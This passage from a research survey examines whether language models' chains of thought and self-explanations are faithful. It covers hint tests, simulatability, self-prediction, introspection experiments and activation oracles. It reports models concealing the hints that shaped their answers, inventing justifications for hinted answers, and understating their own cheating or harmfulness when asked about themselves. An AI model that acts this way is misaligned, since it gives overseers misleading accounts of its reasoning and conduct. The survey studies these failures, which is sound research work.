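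Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint influences the reasoning every time, even though the model mentions it only sometimes. But a model that mentions the hint in one reply out of eight would also have a 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or about 0.88, chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 replies. Someone who reads a single reply would still find no mention of the hint seven times out of eight. Zaman and Srivastava argue that occasional honesty would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but even then, a hint that the model almost never mentions would show almost no growth.

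Their third experiment is more convincing. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning:

direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning).

Suppose the probability p of the hinted answer is 0.10 with no hint and the model's original reasoning. If adding only the hint raises p to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If replacing only the original reasoning with what the model wrote after seeing the hint raises p to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35.

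For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Hints in metadata mostly acted directly, while visual marks acted more through the reasoning. These results suggest that an unmentioned hint often acts through the reasoning as well as through the shortcut straight from the prompt to the answer that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the answers to find where the hint acts. The hint might cause one obvious error or slightly bias many sentences.

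The indirect effect is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer and wasn't just added to justify one already settled. That doesn't make the reasoning a good explanation, because the hint may have slanted the whole argument towards C and a reader would have no way to tell. Except for answers that changed by chance, the test keeps only those the model would not have given without the hint. Even if the model had already learned the facts about copper, they weren't enough to produce the answer C without the hint.

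Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Only 36% of the hint mentions their judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the dots and forgetting tests on cases where none of the hint's words appeared in the reasoning, and their conclusions held.

The 2026 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* replies to them briefly. It accepts that hint tests can overstate the problem but considers any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. It also sorts the failures by how much harm they do. Reasoning that leaves out a shortcut the model took is "lossy, not false" and can still be useful if someone checks it. Reasoning that contains an error that the model silently corrects is partly useful, as when a model calculates that a triangle's longest side is 16 cm and then uses the correct 13 cm in the next step. Reasoning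 that justifies a hinted answer with a process the model did not follow is actively misleading.

One of its examples clearly belongs in the last group. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that would produce the hinted answer. The model's reasoning misstates where the number came from, which is worse than leaving out the hint. But the researchers had to look inside the network to establish this, and a disclosure rate would count this case and the copper example as the same failure.

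False reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models may answer "Yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". At least one answer must be wrong, whatever arguments the model gives. An honest mistake could explain a single contradiction, so repeated contradictions of the same kind are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness.

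### How far the measures agree

If the different tests all measured faithfulness, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, also a chapter of Sun's thesis. For each question, they had a model write several chains of thought and scored them with one test. They then trained the model on the best one, or to prefer the best to the worst, and applied all the tests again. They left out tests that use planted hints because the results depend so much on how researchers identify an admission.

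Training on one of the four editing tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. About half might improve by chance if the tests were unrelated, so the tests are related, but only weakly. Training models to react to inserted mistakes made them worse on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because models score well on the rewording test by keeping their answer the same, but on the other tests by changing it.

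Training on the forgetting test improved scores on the other tests more reliably, with gains in 47 of 55 comparisons. These comparisons covered the four editing tests and a fifth test, which checks whether the answer and the reasoning depend on the same words in the question. The researchers conclude that the forgetting test is the better target for training. However, the gains were small, and none of the tests can be checked against a known true answer. Agreement between the tests could also reflect a shared bias.

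Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look inside the model instead. They record its activations twice, once when it answers directly and once when it answers after writing its reasoning. A sparse autoencoder converts both sets of activations into features. The researchers then remove the features active in both runs from the direct run and measure

Δp = p(answer) − p(answer with the shared features removed).

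A large drop means that the direct answer depended on features that were also active after the reasoning. Across five models and four datasets, the two runs shared many features, but the amount of overlap predicted Δp poorly. Cases with above-average overlap had a large drop 54% of the time, compared with 50% for all cases. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the direct answer did depend on the shared ones.

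Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful, but some of the shared features may simply represent the answer itself. They use only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, and they record the activations at the point where it gives that answer. Removing a feature for "the answer is B" would make B less likely whatever the reasoning contained. In their case study, some of the shared features that influenced the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

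## Whether a model's explanation helps predict its other answers

Tests with planted hints only work on models that follow the hints, which newer models do less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a test that also works on well-behaved models. It measures simulatability, which is how much a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answers to similar questions.

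### Two guesses about the next patient

The test has five steps.

1. A model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second patient whose record differs in one or two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both patients and the first answer, and guesses how the model will answer for the second patient.
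4. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model answers for the second patient, and the researchers check both guesses.

Let A₀ be the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The numerator is the gain in accuracy, and the denominator is the largest gain possible. An NSG of 1 means the explanations led to perfect predictions, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. This was a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG was about 0.347, or 34.7%, which means the explanations cut the predictors' errors by about a third.

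The second patient is always a real one from the same dataset. Earlier studies often edited the first question instead, which can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method, it described a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

The study used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Three datasets are medical, and three concern income, bank marketing and employees who leave their jobs. The last, Moral Machines, is about whom a self-driving car should hit when its brakes fail. The 18 models tested came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models, from these families or others, served as predictors.

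### How much the explanations helped

On average, each of the 18 models' explanations helped predict its other answers. Prediction accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models gave more predictive explanations, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

The benefit varied more between datasets, from an average NSG of 42.8% on the diabetes dataset to 6.0% on Moral Machines. On Moral Machines, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made the predictions worse. GPT-5.2 also gave a misleading explanation in one dilemma, where it chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men.

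Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This was true of 5.8% of explanations from Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% from GPT-5.2 and 15.1% from the smallest Qwen model. These figures may overstate the harm, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right beforehand. Some of the answers may have been unpredictable, but randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain most of the errors. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% achieved with the model's explanations.

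NSG also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often the model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. Better predictors gained less. Based on the accuracies in the paper, explanations removed about 34% of Qwen3-32B's errors as a predictor but only 23% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Today's models are stronger than either, so they might benefit less.

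A predictor can also do well by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the test cases were classifier errors, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%. Predictors that saw only the task description and the possible labels scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they shared at least 40% of the classifiers' errors. Adding explanations changed their scores little. NSG accounts for what a predictor can do without explanations by subtracting that accuracy, but a small gain could still mean that the predictor ignored a good explanation.

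Instructions may not solve this problem. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also uses NSG, tells its predictor to forecast the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. But when Poché and colleagues told their predictors to simulate the classifier, scores generally fell.

### Borrowing another model's explanation

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different family. The other model had given the same answer to the first question and was explaining its own answer. They used the top three models from each family, and excluded predictors related to the writer of the explanation or to the model whose answers they were predicting. The average NSG was:

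| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have knowledge about themselves that an outside observer cannot obtain. The differences between a model's own explanations and borrowed ones are statistically reliable, but the borrowed ones provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore not specific to the model, and may have been general information, such as which symptoms point to heart disease.

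The remaining advantage shows that a model's explanation contains something specific to that model, but not that the model observed how it reached its answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised low pay, a junior position, age and education. The models disagreed about a second employee, who had been there longer and had more education. All five predictors guessed GPT-5.2's answer for this employee correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

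Privileged access could explain this, but so could a consistent belief. Suppose GPT-5.2 learned in training that new employees often leave. That belief could influence the reasons it writes as well as its answers about both employees, even if it has no access to the process behind its first answer. Claude's explanation would be less useful because Claude has different beliefs about why people leave.

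Writing style is a less likely cause of the advantage. Predictors from the explaining model's family were excluded, so the advantage can't come from a predictor understanding its own family's writing better. A predictor might still recognise which model wrote the explanation, or judge from the amount of hedging how close the decision was. Researchers could check this by having one model rewrite every explanation in the same style.

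Mayne and colleagues could test the role of beliefs by showing the outside model many of the target's other answers before asking it for an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* reports a similar comparison. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, using about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, the same number of examples of the other's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. However, the task was different from writing explanations, and an earlier study of the same two models found a self-knowledge advantage with planted hints. The evidence for privileged access is therefore mixed, and Mayne and colleagues' comparison cannot distinguish privileged access from consistent beliefs.

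### People and model judges

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as models. They used yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and created follow-up questions in seven ways. Language models generated some of these follow-ups, while others made a specific change to the original question, such as replacing "all" with "some". Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, first without its explanations and then with them.

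The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses out of 700. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and they were also seeing the questions for the second time, so it is weak support for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently help people. The explanations more clearly raised their confidence, which went from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

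The model judges appeared to benefit far more than the volunteers. Their average accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the judges could reply that they were unable to guess, which counted as an error, while the volunteers had to choose. In one set of questions, GPT-4's chain of thought raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, mostly because GPT-4.1 guessed more often. It guessed on 91.9% of the questions, up from 76.8%, while its accuracy on those guesses rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

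Both studies found that explanations helped model predictors on average and that stronger predictors gained less. Explanations also corrected opposite biases in the two studies. Mayne and colleagues' predictors expected the model's answer to change too often, whereas Hong and Roth's judges tended to repeat the model's first answer. The studies differ mainly on how far the benefit extends to people, whom Mayne and colleagues did not test. Hong and Roth's model judges made the same guess as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, so a high NSG with model predictors is weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

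The studies also differ on which kind of explanation works best. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation written for the user was more predictive than the chain of thought, which was about five times as long. Hong and Roth found little difference between chain of thought and explanations that followed the answer. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Chain of thought raised a judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations after the answer. Naming the sentence with the highest attribution score added 10 to 17 points, while naming the highest-scoring word added almost nothing.

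### Training a model to be predictable

If good explanations make a model easier to predict, predictability can serve as a training reward. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models this way in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

1. The model answers a question and a changed version of it. The change either removes a planted hint or produces a related question.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer for the original question and predicts the answer to the changed one.
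3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. For hints, the rewritten text says outright that the hint influenced the answer.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

For each example, training minimises

−R log p(successful) − 0.4 R log[1 − p(unsuccessful)],

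where p is the probability that the model gives to each piece of reasoning and its answer. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator.

With hints, the simulator has to recognise the answers that a hint changed without raising false alarms about the others. Hase and Potts combine the two as

G-mean = √[share of influenced answers detected × (1 − false alarm rate)].

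On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the detection rate for gpt-oss-120b from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%, which gives a G-mean of at least 0.92. Hase and Potts report an overall improvement of 35 points, and the gains on four datasets ranged from 31 to 48 points. For Qwen3-235B, training beat the best prompt by 25 points, even though that prompt described the test to the model.

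In one example, someone ate the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and the user says they don't think this was wrong. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but justified its agreement by calling the act minor. After training, it wrote that people would usually judge the act unacceptable and that it would change its answer to match the user's view. The simulator could then predict how the model would answer if the user hadn't given an opinion.

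The method helped much less with related questions, where accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the answers also improved, so the gain came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. Training also barely helped with hints against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For these hints, Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. Training on hints did not improve results on related questions, or vice versa, and it usually lowered accuracy on the task itself by 1 or 2 points.

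A reward for predictability can also teach a model to write explanations that convince a particular simulator. *Would this change your answer?* found that explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and many were wrong. The models were trained to imitate explanations written by investigators and were not rewarded directly for predictability, but the result shows why a method should be tested with several simulators.

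### Why a predictive explanation can be unfaithful

NSG measures only how much an explanation helps predict a model's answers, so Mayne and colleagues go too far in describing explanations with an NSG of 1 as perfectly faithful. Suppose someone who cannot add reads Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one. They could use that method to predict Haiku's answer to 47 + 38 even if Haiku had never carried anything, because any correct method gives 85.

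An explanation can also show what a model treats as true about a topic without showing how the model reached its answer. In one chain of thought from Hong and Roth's second study, the model wrote that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", so the judge could correctly predict that the model would give no date when asked when that office was founded. Hong and Roth also had the judge use one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting other models' answers, so much of the useful information was about the passage rather than Llama's decision process. Hong and Roth therefore do not claim that predictive explanations are faithful.

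False explanations can also be predictive when two features usually occur together. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone from Northfield and nobody else, but explains a rejection by the applicant's missed payments. In the lender's records, most applicants from Northfield have missed payments and most others have not. Among ten similar files, nine fit this pattern, and one belongs to an applicant from Northfield with a clean record. A predictor that trusts the explanation gets nine right. If it would have got six right without the explanation, the NSG is

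(0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

This explanation names the wrong cause, yet its score is about twice the best among the 18 models. Using real records avoids impossible cases but also preserves such correlations. Only the applicant with the clean record can show that the explanation is false, and if the data include no such person, an auditor has to invent one.

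## Asking a model how it usually behaves

A user who asks a model "Do you change a correct answer when someone disagrees?" is requesting a global explanation in conversation, because the question is about the model's habits rather than a single answer. A reliable reply would save the work of collecting and summarising many decisions, as GloVE does, and could cover situations that are hard to test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do something, then compared the predictions with their actual behaviour. The predictions were poor, and asking the models about AI agents in general instead of about themselves worked just as well.

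### Giving in, subject by subject

One of the nine tests measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The test uses 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard exam. The measured rate for each subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

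The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. As with the neuron labels, correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all too low can still score 1. Predicting the same rate for every subject scores 0 because it does not distinguish between subjects. Blandfort and Pawar measure errors in the overall level separately.

Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject when asked in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. Showing it the exact test items and asking for a prediction on each raised the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour to 0.20. The average rate at which other models changed their answers had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's behaviour, and calculating it required no questions to Llama.

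### Results on all nine tests

The other tests cover exam accuracy, demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure, and several kinds of misconduct by AI agents. The 12 entries represent nine models, because Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each took part with and without reasoning. The average correlations with a model's measured behaviour were:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
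|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, given its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given those same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, given the items and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the items | 0.35 |
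| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself made no significant difference (0.24 versus 0.28). Blandfort and Pawar had predicted in their preregistration that it would have no meaningful advantage.

The 0.35 overstates how much better other models' answers are, because averaging several predictions removes some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. Their average correlation was 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The 0.53 is a useful reference point, but calculating it requires measurements of other models in the same situations, which a developer may not have.

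Larger models did not predict their own behavior significantly better. The estimated improvement in plain self-report was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate gain is still possible.

### How much was there to know?

Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the measurements. If a model's true rate of giving in is 30%, a test with 20 questions will typically miss it by about 10 percentage points. Even someone who knew every true rate could not predict these random errors. The noise ceiling is the correlation that such a perfect predictor would achieve:

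ceiling = √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in measured rates that reflects true differences. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has one of 10. Reliability is then 15² / (15² + 10²), or about 0.69, and the ceiling is 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimated reliability by simulating repeat measurements, and left out combinations of model and test where it was below 0.5. With the exact items, the models' predictions about themselves reached a median of 27% of the ceiling. Other models' behaviour reached 69%.

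A model also has little to know about itself if all models behave alike. With r as the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, and c as the ceiling, the share of reliable variation specific to the model is roughly

1 − (r / c)².

This figure was about 4% for exam accuracy, because models tend to find the same subjects hard, so the failure to find self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models lack it. The figure was about 97% for a test of whether an airline assistant breaks company policy, where self-prediction with the items scored only 0.11. But that test had just seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of each long conversation.

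The test of demographic bias is more informative. About 76% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and the models had all the information they needed to simulate their own decisions. Yet their predictions about themselves scored 0.26, the same as their predictions about AI agents in general. Adding self-predictions to other models' behaviour did improve prediction slightly on this test, as it did for sycophancy. That improvement could come from self-knowledge or just from a better reading of the questions.

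### "I would not"

When asked about "you" rather than AI agents in general, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower on the six tests where a high rate is harmful. They predicted rates 7 points higher for exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable. Blandfort and Pawar describe this as a flattering bias, though they added the analysis after seeing the final results.

Part of the difference may come from how models interpret the question. A model asked what it would do tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and predict exactly 0%, but the same model estimates a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Models were also more likely to deny misconduct when the question named it. One Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to zero when the question explained that cheating meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

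Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking a model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, to reduce the bias. This changed the average error from 19 points too low to 7 points too low, but it did not make the predictions more accurate for a particular model. The typical size of an error was 27 points, compared with 25 when models were asked about themselves. On the cheating test, the models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

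### Training on a record that goes out of date

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. They measured how much each model favoured the answer "yes" in different categories of question, trained it to predict these measurements, and tested it on new categories. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation between predictions and measurements rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

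The same weights produce a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour, so training the descriptions can change the behaviour too. Training shifted Llama's preference for "yes" by an average of 0.27 and Gemma-4-31B's by 0.05. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama also partly described its old behaviour, but in their table its predictions fitted its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). None of the training sets improved self-prediction across the main tests.

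A restraint on the behaviour may reduce the problem. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing a cue, such as a hint, would change its answer. The correct explanations came from the model's behaviour before training. The training minimised

−log p(correct explanation) + λ × (difference between old and new behaviour),

where λ sets how strongly the second term holds the behaviour in place. The behaviour still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the restraint, explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

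Guo and colleagues then used activation patching on the hint task. Changes that affected the model's answer also affected its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the restraint. This is good evidence that the answers and explanations came to share some computation. But each explanation concerned one cue in one prompt, not how often the model behaves in a certain way.

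### Habits that models can name

Betley and colleagues (2025) reported much better self-knowledge after training models on examples of a habit without describing it. One model learned to choose risky gambles over smaller certain rewards, and another to write insecure code. The models could then describe these habits.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that produces this effect. They trained a very small add-on to a single layer and asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The model trained on gambles named its habit every time, and the one trained on insecure code did so 85% of the time. In a game where the model had to get the user to say a secret word, it identified the word in 56% to 66% of answers.

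Adding one fixed direction to the activations had nearly the same effect as the add-on. The directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and each produced correct self-descriptions in the other setting only 10% to 22% of the time. The training therefore seems to create a separate change for each habit rather than a general ability to observe behaviour.

A direction that pushes a model towards risk could also make it answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. That answer would be another instance of the habit and would not require information about the model's past choices. Asking the same model what AI agents in general prefer would help to show whether its answer reflects the habit or such information, but Bozoukov and colleagues did not report this comparison.

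*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions change when a habit is reversed. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general, then trained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harm.

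For the trivia models, the average scores from 0 to 1 were:

| | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The models' self-ratings fell after the corrective training, as they should have, but much further than the harmfulness of their replies. The gap was mainly in the two smaller models, which still behaved badly. Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, so the harm score of 0.43 overstates how harmful the replies typically were and may exaggerate the gap. Even so, someone relying on the smaller models' self-ratings would have thought the correction more successful than it was.

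### Predicting the next answer

Models can also learn to predict their own answers to individual prompts. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their reply to a given prompt, such as what its second letter would be. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, so the advantage did not come only from one model being more capable.

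They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which is hard to explain if it only memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model predicts its own behaviour by simulating its reply. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then report the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer texts, such as the main character of a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy. It was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

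*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two learn differently, not because it can observe its internal states. An outside observer can also make some of the reports that look like self-knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting for how random its word choices are, but another model did equally well when given the same prompt and text.

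More recent work still finds some advantage. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests models on their own arbitrary preferences, where general knowledge helps less, and reports evidence of introspection. Mayne and colleagues also found a small advantage for models' explanations of their own individual answers.

Training a model to predict its answers to single prompts does not seem to improve its reports of how it usually behaves. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on Llama-3.3-70B, the model's accuracy at these predictions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its plain self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models they tested showed a similar pattern.

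### Noticing a planted concept

The most direct evidence that a model can report an internal state comes from experiments that change that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude's activations on a prompt about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average activations for other words, and used the difference to represent the concept. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, injected the concept in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

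Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own output. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make Claude say "yes" more often, which rules out a general bias towards agreement.

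In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's previous reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Claude's answer therefore depended on earlier activations as well as the visible text.

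Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, the models could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

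This is a strong objection to treating detection alone as introspection. It is less convincing against Lindsey's 20% result, because a model can notice something unusual without knowing that the concept is dust. Singh and colleagues also could not test the Claude models, and they do not conclude that models lack introspection. Lindsey agrees that the ability is unreliable and usually fails.

### A possible way to reconcile the results

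One hypothesis is that models can report strong, recently trained habits but not their ordinary tendencies. A habit that comes from one fixed direction is present in the activations whatever the prompt, including when the user asks about the habit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that models may use related mechanisms to name such habits and to detect injected concepts. By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar suggest, as an interpretation rather than a finding, that no single run of the network represents Llama's tendency to give in more often in some subjects than in others, because this tendency exists only as a pattern across many runs.

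Some of the evidence fits. Bozoukov and colleagues used one direction to produce a habit that the model could report, while Blandfort and Pawar found that models had almost no self-specific knowledge of their ordinary rates of behaviour. But the studies differ in more than strength and recency. Bozoukov and colleagues asked about one overall trait, such as risk or safety, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's correlations depend on knowing how behaviour varies between conditions. A model that correctly described itself as sycophantic, but gave the same rate for every subject, would score zero on the second measure.

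The results from Vaugrante and colleagues' smaller models are a problem for the hypothesis, because the models' self-ratings followed the direction of their latest training more closely than how harmful they still were. A model may therefore describe the behaviour its recent training pushed it towards, even when that training only partly worked.

Researchers could run a better test by training a model to give in often in chemistry and rarely in history, varying how strong the habit is and how much unrelated training follows. They could then ask the model for its rate in each subject, ask it the same questions about AI agents in general, and repeat both sets of questions with a copy without this training. If only the trained model's answers about itself matched the new pattern, that would be good evidence that it could report the habit. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes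 a complementary test of whether a model's decisions and its reports about them share the same computation.

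## Translating internal activations into sentences: activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Claude Opus 4.1 could name a concept planted in its activations only about a fifth of the time. Researchers have therefore tried training a second model, called a verbaliser, to put the first model's activations into words. The two main designs are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation without needing a question. Both write ordinary sentences, so nobody has to label their output, as someone must with the features of a sparse autoencoder, but some of these sentences are fluent but false.

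### How an activation oracle works

Suppose a model has read a film review. A researcher copies the model's activations at three positions in layer 18 and gives the oracle the prompt "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The three question marks after the layer number are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, software adds one copied activation at each of them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use the formula

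h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the copied activation, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The scaling makes the two equally long, so that neither drowns out the other. The oracle never sees the review itself.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Karvonen and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about a million examples of three kinds:

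- Questions about hidden instructions. The activations come from a conversation where the model had instructions to talk like a pirate, for instance, and the oracle has to describe the assistant's tone.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true.
- Predictions of up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

The third kind needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples. An earlier verbaliser by Pan and colleagues (2024) used only the first kind. Oracles trained on all three kinds did best in ten of twelve comparisons.

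### Secrets that are not in the text

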